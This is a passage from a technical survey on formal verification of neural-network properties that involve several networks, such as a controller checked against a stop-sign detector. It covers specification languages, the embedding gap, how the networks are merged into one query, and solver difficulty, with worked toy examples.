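                    => f x ! 0 >= 1
```

Here `x ! i` is the i-th entry of x. Vehicle accepts several networks and nested applications such as `g (f x)`. Its compiler can turn one specification into queries for Marabou, a loss function for training the network towards the property, and a statement in Agda for use in a proof about the whole system. The compiler does not extend what Marabou can verify. For properties outside that range, it reports an error and explains which part of the property caused it, which is useful because some Vehicle specifications run to more than 300 lines.

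Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer published an earlier property language in 2021 as part of DNNV, a framework for running different verifiers on the same problem. Daggitt and colleagues group DNNV with CAISAR as tools that focus on making verifiers interchangeable and don't cover training. Cordeiro and colleagues note that DNNV lacks strong typing.

### The embedding gap

Every version of the toy property assumes that the numbers in the formula are the numbers the network receives. In a real system, other software usually rescales measurements before they reach the network and may convert the outputs back. The engineer thinks in metres or brightness levels, while the verifier works with the rescaled numbers. Alberti and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for cases where the specification doesn't record this conversion, so the property checked can differ from the one intended.

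The first ACAS Xu property shows how far apart the two can be. It states that if the intruder is distant and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below 1500. To get this score, the system multiplies the network's raw output by about 373.95 and adds 7.52. The limit for the raw output is therefore

(1500 − 7.52) / 373.95 ≈ 3.99.

This is the number in the query, and an aviation expert who read it could not tell whether it was right.

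Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" more broadly. They divide a safety proof for a program with a learned component into three steps. The first is to prove that the network f has some property Ξ, stated in rescaled numbers. The second is to prove that any network with property Ξ, combined with the conversions before and after it, has a property Φ stated in real units. The third is to prove that the whole system is safe if its learned component has property Φ. Network verifiers are good at the first step and proof assistants at the third, but neither suits the second. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical method for this second step.

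Vehicle automates this step. In the worked example, a network steers a car on a straight road in a crosswind, using the current and the previous reading of its distance from the centre line. If both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network's output plus twice the current reading minus the previous one must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. The software rescales readings from the range −4 to 4 metres to the range 0 to 1, so a reading of r metres enters the network as (r + 4)/8. The limit of −3.25 metres thus becomes 0.09375. With x₀ for the rescaled current reading, x₁ for the previous one and y for the output, the compiler turns the lower bound into a search for inputs with

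16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75,

and it generates a second query for the upper bound. The engineer sees neither query. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. Daggitt and colleagues have proved in Agda that the translations to Marabou queries and to loss functions are correct, but not the translation to Agda itself.

They also write that CAISAR doesn't solve the embedding gap. That claim seems too strong for rescaling, since Alberti and colleagues state the ACAS Xu property in its original units, define the conversions in WhyML and have CAISAR build them into the network file. However, verifiers did worse with the conversions built in. PyRAT proved six of the ten ACAS Xu properties in the usual rescaled form but only two in original units, and ran out of time on the rest. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties for which none should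 exist.

The gap matters more with a specification network, because f and g may each have their own conversion. Suppose the controller expects brightness p, from 0 to 255, as p/255, while the detector expects (p − 128)/128. A pixel of brightness 200 should then enter f as 0.784 and g as 0.5625. If the engineer copies the equalities from the toy query, both networks receive 0.784, which to the detector means a brightness of 228. A black pixel for the controller is a medium grey for the detector, and the detector never receives anything darker. The solver would then prove or refute a statement about two different pictures. The correct assertion in VNN-LIB 2.0 is

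```
(assert (== U[0,0] (- (* 1.9921875 X[0,0]) 1.0)))
```

for the first pixel, and likewise for all the others. In CAISAR or Vehicle, the engineer can write the two conversions once, as functions, and apply each network to its own version of x.

The table compares the three languages on these points.

| | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same input for two networks | One equality per number | Same variable in both applications | Same variable in both applications |
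| Output of one network as input to another | Equalities between output and input variables | `g @@ (f @@ x)` | `g (f x)` |
| "Not" and "implies" | Neither, so the author negates by hand | Both | Both |
| "For every ... there is ..." | Not expressible | Expressible, but not directly supported by the translation | Expressible, but the compiler reports an error |
| Rescaling of inputs | Arithmetic in the assertions | Functions, which CAISAR builds into the network | Functions, which the compiler eliminates |
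| Numeric types | ONNX types or `real` | Double-precision floating point | Real numbers |

None of the three can yet verify a property that combines "for every" with "there is", though CAISAR and Vehicle let the engineer write one.

### Support among verifiers

The 2026 competition used both versions of VNN-LIB. According to Ladner and colleagues, all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in versions 1.0 and 2.0, so a tool could take part without supporting version 2.0. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0. These four had 50 queries each, for a total of 200 of the competition's 3,618. The tools handled most of the 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when they met a construct they did not support. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

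A tool can support version 2.0 without supporting several networks. The standard lets a tool declare that it accepts only queries about a single network, an option Roy and colleagues included so that developers could adopt the new format without adding all its features. Entries in two of the 2.0-only benchmarks, "isomorphic_acasxu" and "monotonic_acasxu", are better evidence, because their names suggest properties that compare two networks or two runs of one. By their developers' accounts, six of the thirteen tools entered them: α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA, n2v and SuperSimple. PyRAT's developers report that they added support for several networks and inputs this year. But a tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, far fewer than even the smallest image networks in the 2022 tests.

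Some tools support only part of VNN-LIB 2.0. When Shriver submitted his new verifier, Agate, its parser did not support strict inequalities, so it would have rejected the last line of the stop-sign query, `(< Y[0,0] 1.0)`. Replacing `<` with `<=` avoids the problem but makes the requirement slightly stricter, because the controller's output must then exceed 1 rather than be at least 1. The toy controller still passes, because its output is at least 1.1 wherever the detector fires.

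## How do the checked network and its specification networks become one query?

Tool developers must combine the checked network, the specification networks and the condition that links them into one mathematical problem for a solver. They either write each network as constraints and give the solver all the constraints together, or join the networks into a larger one whose single output shows whether an input violates the property. The first method suits solvers that accept logical formulas, and the second suits the many verifiers that accept only one network per query.

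### A single list of constraints

Xie and colleagues chose the first method for their prototype. Every neuron has a variable X for its output, and every ReLU neuron also has an auxiliary variable Y for the sum that enters the ReLU. If the neuron receives the values X₁ to Xₖ and has bias b, its constraints are

Y = w₁X₁ + ... + wₖXₖ + b,

Y ≤ 0 → X = 0,

Y > 0 → X = Y.

The formula for a whole network joins the constraints of all its neurons with "and". Once the input variables have values, the formula holds exactly when every other variable has the value that the network would compute.

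The formulas for f and g use different variables for hidden neurons and outputs, so only the input connects them. The formulas can share one set of input variables, or each can have its own set, with extra constraints that make the two sets equal. In the 2022 tests on traffic signs, the detector property involved 256 pixels, 79 other neurons in f and 17 in g. Encoding it requires 352 neuron variables with a shared input, or 608 variables and 256 equalities with separate inputs.

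The last step is to add the negated property. For the toy property from the first section, the complete query is:

- Input region: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- Detector: z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and h1 = ReLU(z1)
- Controller: z2 = x1 − 0.2, h2 = ReLU(z2), z3 = x2 − 0.2, h3 = ReLU(z3) and y = h2 + h3
- Violation: h1 ≥ 0.5 and y < 1

A solver can show by cases that this system has no solution. Each of the three ReLUs is either on (its input is positive) or off, which gives eight combinations. The condition h1 ≥ 0.5 excludes the four in which the detector's ReLU is off. It also implies that x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, and since neither x1 nor x2 exceeds 1, both are at least 0.5. The controller's two ReLUs are therefore on, which leaves one combination. In that case y equals x1 + x2 − 0.4, so y is at least 1.1, which contradicts y < 1.

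The list doesn't identify g as the specification. Xie and colleagues point out that the logic doesn't depend on how many networks a query contains or which of them are specification networks. Negating the property negates only its postcondition, so the ReLU constraints never appear under a "not". Marabou and two older solvers, Planet and Reluplex, can therefore take such queries.

Other solvers don't accept "if ... then" constraints but do accept linear inequalities in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Such a problem is called a mixed-integer linear program. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe how to write a ReLU in this form, using an encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake. Let z be the neuron's input and h its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The encoding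 adds a switch δ, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u · δ, h ≤ z − l · (1 − δ).

If δ = 0, the third inequality forces h to 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If δ = 1, the second and fourth inequalities give h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. For the toy detector, z1 lies between −1 and 1, so the last two inequalities become h1 ≤ δ and h1 ≤ z1 + 1 − δ.

This encoding requires the bounds l and u before the search starts. Bunel and colleagues obtain them either by propagating intervals through the network or from a relaxation, which takes more computation but gives tighter bounds.

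### A single network with one output

If a verifier accepts only one network, the engineer can also build the property into that network. Bunel and colleagues reduce every property to the sign of a single number, a method that dates back at least to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017). To check that an output y exceeds a constant k, they add a final layer that computes y − k and ask whether the result is positive for all inputs.

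More complicated conditions work the same way. Let p and q be the scores of conditions P and Q, where a positive score means the condition is true and a negative score means it is false.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| y ≥ k | y − k |
| P and Q | min(p, q) |
| P or Q | max(p, q) |
| not P | −p |
| if P then Q | max(−p, q) |

"And" becomes a minimum because the smaller of two numbers is positive only if both are. "Or" becomes a maximum because the larger is positive if at least one of them is. If the score is exactly zero, whether the condition is true depends on whether its inequalities are strict.

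Both operations can be built from ReLUs:

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q),

min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q).

With p = 5 and q = 3, the minimum is 5 − ReLU(2) = 3. With p = 3 and q = 5, the ReLU is 0 and the minimum is 3 again. If there are more than two conditions, the engineer combines them two at a time.

In these formulas, one of the numbers has to bypass the ReLU. Some verifiers accept only networks in which each layer feeds the next, so Bunel and colleagues use a second ReLU to carry the number forward:

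max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − l) + l.

Here l is a lower bound on q. Since q − l is never negative, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged.

These rules also cover the original controller with its four commands. The violation score for the stop-sign property is then

min(g − 0.5, max(left − decelerate, right − decelerate, accelerate − decelerate)).

The maximum of three numbers takes two ReLUs and the minimum one more, so the whole property adds three ReLUs to the two networks.

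*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes another way to express "or". It encodes the condition "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3" as ReLU(y2 − y1) + ReLU(y2 − y3), which is positive exactly when at least one of the comparisons is true. If both are false, the sum is 0 regardless of how much they fail by, so it contains less information than the maximum.

The merged network contains the two networks side by side. If they have the same depth, its first weight matrix is f's stacked on top of g's. Each later matrix has f's weights in one corner, g's in the opposite corner and zeros elsewhere, so the two computations don't mix until the layers that express the property. Bunel and colleagues built test networks this way from two identical copies of a random network. The last layer subtracts one copy's output from the other's and adds a constant m, so the output is always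 m. If g has fewer layers than f, extra neurons carry g's output forward.

With a single output, one procedure handles properties with several "or" clauses, which earlier work split into separate queries. *DNNV* (2021) also splits a property into a set of queries, each in the form that the chosen verifier accepts, such as local robustness. The queries all hold exactly when the original property does. Bunel and colleagues note that their single-output form doesn't make a problem easier to solve.

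### The violation margin of the toy property

For the toy property, the violation score is

v(x) = min(g(x) − 0.5, 1 − f(x)).

It is positive when the detector's output is above its threshold and the controller's is too low. With the formula for the minimum, v = g − 0.5 − ReLU(g + f − 1.5), and the merged network is

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x1 − 0.2), h3 = ReLU(x2 − 0.2),

k1 = ReLU(h1), k2 = ReLU(h1 + h2 + h3 − 1.5),

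v = k1 − k2 − 0.5.

The neuron k1 only copies h1, so that the detector's output reaches the last layer. The verifier now has a network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and one output, and the question is whether v can reach 0 or more on the square. The four inputs from the first section have these scores:

| x1 | x2 | g − 0.5 | 1 − f | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
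| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

No input scores higher than the one in the second row. Let s = x1 + x2. If s is below 1, the detector outputs 0 and v is at most −0.5. If s is at least 1, then g − 0.5 = s − 1.5. Also, f is at least s − 0.4, so 1 − f is at most 1.4 − s. As s increases, s − 1.5 rises and 1.4 − s falls. They are equal at s = 1.45, where both are −0.05, so the smaller of the two never exceeds −0.05. The score v reaches this value at every point of the square with x1 + x2 = 1.45. Since the maximum is negative, no counterexample exists.

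The maximum also measures how far the property is from failing. At every input, either g is at most 0.45 or f is at least 1.05, so the property would still hold even if both outputs were off by any amount less than 0.05. Bunel and colleagues score satisfaction rather than violation, so in their version the network's minimum is +0.05, which they call the margin by which the property holds.

The size of this margin depends on the units, so only its sign has a fixed meaning. If the detector's developers multiplied its output and threshold by 10, the property would stay the same, but the maximum of v would change from −0.05 to about −0.09.

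For a general threshold t, the maximum of v is 0.2 − t/2. At t = 0.3 it is 0.05, which v reaches at inputs such as (0.7, 0.65), where g = 0.35 and f = 0.95. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, call an input with the worst score a most-violating counterexample. These take longer to find because the verifier can't stop at the first violation. When Boetius, Leue and Sutter used counterexamples to correct faulty networks, repair was consistently faster if the verifier stopped at the first one.

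An input that scores exactly zero may or may not be a counterexample. At t = 0.4 the maximum of v is 0 and the property holds, because f is exactly 1 wherever v is 0. But the counterexample from the first section, (0.65, 0.65) at t = 0.3, also scores 0, because the detector only just fires. Bunel and colleagues had a related problem when they used a mixed-integer solver to find any input whose score was zero or on the wrong side of it. The solver sometimes returned a false counterexample with a score of zero. On the benchmark where this happened, the errors disappeared when they had the solver minimise the output instead.

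### Auxiliary networks that generate and test inputs

A minimum built from ReLUs is itself a small neural network. Boetius and Leue (2023) generalize this idea in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*. They consider hyperproperties, which compare several runs of the same network, and describe each with two auxiliary networks. The first generates the inputs to be compared. The second takes those inputs and the checked network's outputs and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the requirement holds.

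One example is global robustness, which requires that if two inputs differ by at most δ in every coordinate, their outputs differ by at most ε. A verifier that accepts only a range for each input number can't directly require two inputs to be close together. The query therefore takes an input x and a shift τ, with each coordinate of τ between −δ and δ. The first auxiliary network outputs x and x + τ, after clipping any coordinate that has left the permitted range. On the toy square, x = (0.95, 0.5) and τ = (0.1, 0) give (0.95, 0.5) and (1, 0.5). Two copies of the checked network process the pair, and the second auxiliary network computes ε minus the largest difference between their outputs. Clipping, absolute values and the largest difference can all be written using minima and maxima, so ReLUs are enough.

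The verifier receives one merged network and checks that its output is never negative. Boetius and Leue prove that the output is never negative exactly when the checked network has the original property. The verifier must accept networks with branches, because the inputs go both to the copies and directly to the second auxiliary network. Boetius and Leue recommend α,β-CROWN for this reason, but they report no experiments. The merged network grows with the number of runs. For example, the merged network needs A copies of the checked network to check that a sensitive attribute with A possible values never changes a classification.

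Boetius and Leue construct both auxiliary networks by hand. They derive the weights from the definition of the property, so the networks express it exactly. A stop-sign detector has no such definition, so it is trained on examples and only approximates the condition that the engineer has in mind. It still formally fits their scheme, because their definition requires only that the auxiliary networks be neural networks. The engineer could place the detector g inside the second auxiliary network, which would then return max(0.5 − g(x), f(x) − 1). The merged query would still express the relation between f and g exactly, except on inputs where g equals 0.5.

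Even a network built by hand can express the wrong property. In another example, Boetius and Leue want output j never to increase when input i increases. Their first network orders the two values of input i correctly but lets the other inputs differ between the two runs. Two runs with the same value of input i would then have to give the same output j regardless of the other inputs, so only a network whose output j does not depend on any other input could pass. Monotonicity usually requires the other inputs to be equal in both runs, which the first network could ensure by copying them from one run to the other.

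### Graph editing in CAISAR

Merging by hand is laborious, and the result has to change whenever the property does. CAISAR automates it. Alberti and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a property of two networks, one of which occurs twice:

nn₂(nn₁(x₀'), x₀' + e) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

Here x₀, x₀' and e are numbers within given bounds. CAISAR first converts the networks into its own graph format, whose nodes are operations such as addition or matrix multiplication. It then searches the formula from the outside inwards for expressions that VNN-LIB can't represent. If it can translate such an expression into graph nodes, it adds them to a new network and replaces the expression with that network's output.

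For this formula, the new network nn₃ takes one input, a list of the three numbers x₀, x₀' and e. "Gather" nodes pick out each number, and an "Add" node computes x₀' + e. One copy of nn₁ processes x₀, and a second copy processes x₀'. A "Concat" node joins the second copy's output to x₀' + e to form the input of nn₂. A last "Add" node sums the outputs of nn₂ and the first copy of nn₁. The formula becomes nn₃(x₀, x₀', e) > 0, which an ordinary verifier can read together with the new ONNX file.

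The method works only if the verifier supports all the operations in the new file. ONNX has an "If" operation, for example, but few verifiers accept it, so Alberti and colleagues translate only simple arithmetic. Marabou doesn't support "Concat", so it failed on all ten ACAS Xu properties once CAISAR had built the unit conversions into the networks. For the same reason, Marabou can't be used for their test in which one network feeds another.

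CAISAR can also slow verification because it treats an input as a flat list of single numbers and processes them through many small nodes, whereas verifiers work fastest on whole arrays. On the same ACAS Xu properties, PyRAT needed 38 seconds instead of 19 for one of the two it could still prove. Another verifier, nnenum, was affected much less. It settled seven of the ten within nine seconds each and crashed on the other three, which Alberti and colleagues attribute to a known bug in how it reads ONNX files. The overhead could be much larger for a stop-sign property, since a 16-by-16 image has 256 inputs and the ACAS Xu networks have only five. Alberti and colleagues leave open how much of a specification should move into the network.

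### Networks that expect different images

So far, f and g have received the same list of numbers, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues. But in a car, a detector from another supplier may expect a higher resolution, a different part of the picture or a different brightness scale. Then either the inputs can't be set equal number by number, or doing so compares two different pictures, as in the earlier example with two brightness scales.

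The query therefore needs a common input, usually the image c as the camera delivers it, and an explicit transformation from c to each network's input. If T_f and T_g are the transformations for f and g, the query is whether the region contains an image c such that g(T_g(c)) ≥ 0.5 and f(T_f(c)) < 1.

The toy networks show what can go wrong without this step. Suppose the camera records a strip of four pixels, c1 to c4. The controller receives the strip at half resolution, so its inputs are the averages (c1 + c2)/2 and (c3 + c4)/2. The detector receives only the middle pixels, c2 and c3. Both networks take two numbers between 0 and 1, so an engineer could equate the inputs and obtain the proof from the previous sections. But on the strip (0, 1, 1, 0), the detector receives (1, 1) and outputs 1, well above its threshold, while the controller receives (0.5, 0.5) and outputs 0.6, so it doesn't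 brake. The correct query has a counterexample with a violation score of 0.4, but the simpler query has none.

Many transformations cost the solver little. Cropping selects pixels, averaging adds them with fixed weights, and a fixed brightness scaling multiplies and shifts them. All of these are linear apart from a constant, so the engineer can combine them with the first layer of each network without adding a ReLU. In the four-pixel example, the first layer of the merged network becomes

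h1 = ReLU(c2 + c3 − 1),

h2 = ReLU(0.5c1 + 0.5c2 − 0.2),

h3 = ReLU(0.5c3 + 0.5c4 − 0.2),

and the rest stays the same. The bounds now apply to c1 to c4. If the engineer set bounds only on each network's own inputs, the solver could combine two views that no single camera image produces.

Other steps are harder to include. Some software divides each image by its own standard deviation, which isn't a piecewise linear operation, and rounding to whole brightness levels introduces jumps. A crop around an object located by another program depends on the image's content, so the query would have to include that program too. If the two networks use different cameras, no fixed formula connects their images, and the query would need a model of how one scene appears in both images.

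VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the engineer write linear transformations as arithmetic, but in the grammar of Roy and colleagues every variable belongs to a declared network. The camera image, a four-pixel strip, is not the input of f or g, so the query has no variable for it. One solution is to declare a third network that takes the image as input and returns both views as outputs. The engineer can then equate one view with the input of f and the other with the input of g. Like the auxiliary networks of Boetius and Leue, this third network needs no training, because the crop and the averages determine its weights.

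## Why are queries with several networks harder to solve?

Merging a controller and a detector into one file gives the solver a larger ReLU network. The query stays in the same class of problems, but it contains more neurons, and the solver's approximations can lose the connection between the networks. How much of that connection they lose depends on whether the networks share an input or one feeds the other.

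### The worst case

ReLU verification is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but a fast method of finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Here a solution is a counterexample, and checking one takes a single run of the networks. Proving that no counterexample exists may require ruling out a huge number of cases.

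In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. A small detector therefore doesn't guarantee an easy query. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks that use only ReLUs and fills a gap in an earlier proof. A counterexample is a list of real numbers that can be checked quickly only if they don't have too many digits, and the earlier proof didn't include an argument for this limit.

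Researchers usually show that a problem is this hard by turning logic puzzles into instances of it. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. A network can add up one such neuron per clause, and the sum is 0 exactly when the choice solves the puzzle. Additional neurons reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The 2026 competition included 100 such queries, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. According to Ladner and colleagues, these queries are meant to catch faulty verifiers, because the right answer is known in advance.

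Most queries are far easier than the worst case. Their difficulty depends largely on the number of unstable neurons, meaning ReLUs whose input can be positive or negative within the region. A stable neuron is always on or always off there, so it behaves like a linear function. If n neurons are unstable, the solver may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. In the 2022 detector tests on traffic signs, f had 36 hidden neurons and g had 15. If all were unstable, f alone would have about 69 billion combinations, and adding g would multiply that by 32,768.

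One of the competition's benchmarks, Relusplitter, exploits this dependence on unstable neurons. It takes a network and a property from an older benchmark and rewrites the network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the property harder to verify.

A specification network can also reduce the number of cases a solver must check. In the toy property from the first section, seven of the eight combinations occur somewhere on the square, but the detector fires in only one of them. A solver that checks early where the detector fires can discard the other six without examining the controller. Whether the extra network slows the search therefore depends on how soon the solver can determine where the detector fires.

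### Two networks with the same input

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The solver first replaces each unstable ReLU with a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows all of the neuron's possible behaviours and some impossible ones. If the relaxed query has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver splits the problem in two, for example by assuming that one neuron is on in one half and off in the other, and repeats the process on each half.

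The toy property shows what can go wrong when two networks have the same input. As before, the detector and the controller are

g(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and f(x) = ReLU(x1 − 0.2) + ReLU(x2 − 0.2),

and a violation needs g(x) ≥ 0.5 together with f(x) < 1. The simplest approach is to compute an interval for each network separately. The detector's output lies between 0 and 1. Each of the controller's neurons outputs between 0 and 0.8, so f lies between 0 and 1.6. These intervals prove nothing, because they allow g = 1 and f = 0 at the same time. The detector outputs 1 only on a fully bright image and the controller outputs 0 only on a dark one, but once the solver has reduced each network to an interval, it no longer knows that they received the same image.

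A common relaxation, known as the triangle relaxation, keeps the link to the input. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph, these three lines enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. For the detector, z lies between −1 and 1, so the last inequality becomes h ≤ (z + 1)/2 = (x1 + x2)/2. The detector fires only if h ≥ 0.5, which implies x1 + x2 ≥ 1. The controller's output is at least x1 + x2 − 0.4, so it is at least 0.6 whenever the detector fires.

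This is better than 0 but still below 1, so the solver can't yet prove the property. The relaxed query has the false solution x1 = x2 = 0.5, where the detector outputs 0.5 and the controller outputs 0.6. The real detector outputs 0 on this image, but the relaxation makes it fire too early.

Splitting the detector's neuron corrects this. If the neuron is off, its output is 0, so the detector doesn't fire and no violation is possible. If it is on, its output is exactly x1 + x2 − 1. The detector then fires only when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, which gives f ≥ 1.1 and proves the property.

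Splitting the controller's neurons helps much less. If either is off, one pixel is at most 0.2, so the detector's output is at most 0.2 and the detector can't fire. If both are on, the two pixels lie between 0.2 and 1, and the detector's z lies between −0.6 and 1. The triangle is now slightly smaller, and firing implies x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2. The solver now has an exact description of the controller, but this gives only f ≥ 0.8, which is still not enough.

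| Method | Lower bound on f where g fires | Upper bound on the violation score | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.6 | 0.13 | no |
| Triangle relaxation, both controller neurons split | 0.8 | 0.08 | no |
| Triangle relaxation, detector neuron split | 1.1 | −0.05 | yes |

As in the previous section, the violation score is the smaller of g(x) − 0.5 and 1 − f(x). Its true maximum is −0.05.

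The solver may therefore have to branch on neurons inside the specification. Neural predicates add this work, since a condition written as ranges on the inputs has no neurons to split. A strategy for choosing which neuron to split must also consider both networks. If it split only neurons in the checked network, on the assumption that the specification is fixed, it would never finish the toy query with this relaxation.

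Solvers can also split the input region. Cutting the square into quarters and applying the triangle relaxation to each proves the toy property too. According to its developers, the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Splitting inputs works well with two pixels, but halving the range of each of the 256 pixels of a traffic-sign image would produce 2²⁵⁶ pieces.

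Even after the right split, a verifier that reads only merged networks has to handle the ReLU that computes the minimum in the violation score. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unstable neuron with straight lines and adjusts their slopes to get the tightest result. For the toy property, the choice of slope determines how much weight the bound gives to each condition. If the solver looks only at g − 0.5, the score could be as high as 0.5. If it looks only at 1 − f, the score could be 0.4, which happens when x1 + x2 is 1. But the smaller of two numbers is never above their average, and with the detector's neuron on, the average is at most

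½(x1 + x2 − 1.5) + ½(1.4 − x1 − x2) = −0.05.

A slope of one half weights the two conditions equally, which is enough to prove the property. In larger queries the best weights aren't obvious, so the tool searches for them by gradient ascent.

### One network feeding another

In a chain, the output of one network is the input of the next. Suppose a small network turns a number s between 0 and 1 into the two-pixel image (s, 1 − s). The total brightness is always 1, so the toy detector outputs 0 on every such image. A solver that records only an interval for each pixel gets the range 0 to 1 for both, and from these it can only compute that the detector's output is between 0 and 1. The pixel intervals are correct and as tight as possible, but they don't help bound the detector's output because they don't record that the pixels sum to 1.

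The solver can again remove the uncertainty by tracking how the numbers are related. If it writes both pixels as expressions in s, the detector's sum becomes s + (1 − s) − 1 = 0. PyRAT does something similar with zonotopes, which describe a set of values by a centre and a list of shared error terms. Its developers say these "relational" sets enable it to handle the new queries with several inputs and networks.

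Such expressions are exact only if every neuron is stable. Each unstable neuron adds an error, and later layers can amplify it. If ten outputs of the first network are each uncertain by up to 0.1 and a neuron in the second network adds them, the input to that neuron is uncertain by up to 1. A neuron that would otherwise have been stable may then become unstable, which adds another error and possibly another split. When networks run side by side, an error in one doesn't affect the bounds inside the other.

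Current tools cannot easily handle some chains of networks in their original form. In one of the competition's benchmarks, which comes from databases, a first network predicts which of several second-stage networks should locate a record. This requires switching between networks, which the benchmark's proposers describe as inconvenient or unsupported in verification. They trained a single larger network to replace the whole tree, so a verifier's result applies to that network rather than to the original system.

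Neither of the two CAISAR tests described earlier, one for each arrangement, produced a proof. In the chained test, Alberti and colleagues let each number in the first network's input change by up to 0.01. The verifiers nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour. Maraboupy, the Python version of Marabou, answered "Invalid", which Alberti and colleagues think means that it found a counterexample. This is weak evidence, because maraboupy had also reported false counterexamples on ACAS Xu.

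No verifier finished the test that compared two networks. Alberti and colleagues don't give the sizes of the networks in either test, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difficulty came from the properties themselves and how much from CAISAR's translation, which had also slowed PyRAT on single networks.

Results from the 2026 competition suggest that queries with chained networks can sometimes be solved. Its image-generation benchmark joins a generator to a discriminator, with between 500,000 and 68 million parameters in total. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 queries, proving eight properties and refuting twelve, with an average time limit of about 17 minutes. PyRAT settled 19 and nnenum only one. These networks have just five inputs, and each query restricts them to small ranges, which leaves far fewer neurons unstable than the number of parameters would suggest.

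### When the networks resemble each other

Several shortcuts exploit similarity between the networks in a query. The simplest applies when the same network occurs twice, as in monotonicity or global robustness. If both copies have the same input region, any bound the solver finds for a neuron in one copy is also valid for its counterpart in the other. The `equal-to` statement in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this possible. It saves the solver from computing the bounds twice, but two copies of a network with n unstable neurons still have up to 4ⁿ cases. Bounds that follow from splitting a neuron in one copy also don't apply to the other.

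The solver can't simply copy bounds between networks that Roy and colleagues would mark as `isomorphic-to` each other, because a bound computed with one set of weights can be false for another. It first has to account for the difference in weights.

A more powerful approach is to track the difference between matching neurons. Let z and z′ be the inputs of a neuron in the two runs, and let Δ = z′ − z. A ReLU passes on all of a change, part of it or none of it, so

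min(0, Δ) ≤ ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) ≤ max(0, Δ).

When the toy controller runs on two images that differ by at most 0.1 in each pixel, computing a separate interval for each output places both between 0 and 1.6, so the solver can't exclude a difference of 1.6. If the solver instead tracks the differences between matching neurons, it finds that their inputs differ by at most 0.1, and so do their outputs. The controller adds the outputs of two neurons, so its results for the two images differ by at most 0.2. The solver finds this bound without any splits. The bound is exact, since f rises from 0.6 to 0.8 between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.6).

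To use this inequality, the solver has to process the two runs together, layer by layer, with an extra variable for the difference between each pair of neurons. This is called an interleaved twin encoding. If the solver instead finishes one run before starting the other, the two are linked only at the input, and the bounds become loose, as they did for the detector and controller.

Differential verification applies the same idea to two slightly different networks that receive the same input. Suppose an engineer compresses the toy controller by rounding 0.2 up to 0.25:

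f′(x) = ReLU(x1 − 0.25) + ReLU(x2 − 0.25).

The input of each neuron falls by 0.05, so its output falls by at most 0.05 and never rises. The new controller's output is therefore at most 0.1 below the old one's. This would be within the tolerance of 0.125 in CAISAR's comparison test, whereas computing a separate interval for each controller's output allows a difference of up to 1.6.

In deeper networks, the differences pass through the weights of every layer and can grow. The method works best if the two networks are nearly the same, such as a network and its compressed version, and it loses its advantage as they become less similar. Merging the networks into one file can also hide which neurons correspond to each other, unless the tool records the pairs or recovers them from the file.

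A stop-sign detector and a controller usually have no matching neurons. In the toy example, the detector's only neuron adds the two pixels, while each of the controller's neurons looks at one of them, so there is no meaningful difference to track. The engineer could create some similarity by building the detector on top of the controller's first layers, which the solver would then need to encode only once. But Xie and colleagues advise keeping the two networks independent. If the shared layers fail to register a sign, the detector misses it too, and the property doesn't require the controller to brake.

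### Carrying the detector's condition back to the input

Another approach doesn't need the networks to be similar. The solver works backwards from the detector's output to find which inputs could make it fire, then checks the controller only on those. The exact set of these inputs, called the preimage of the condition, can be very complicated, so the solver computes a simpler set that contains it.

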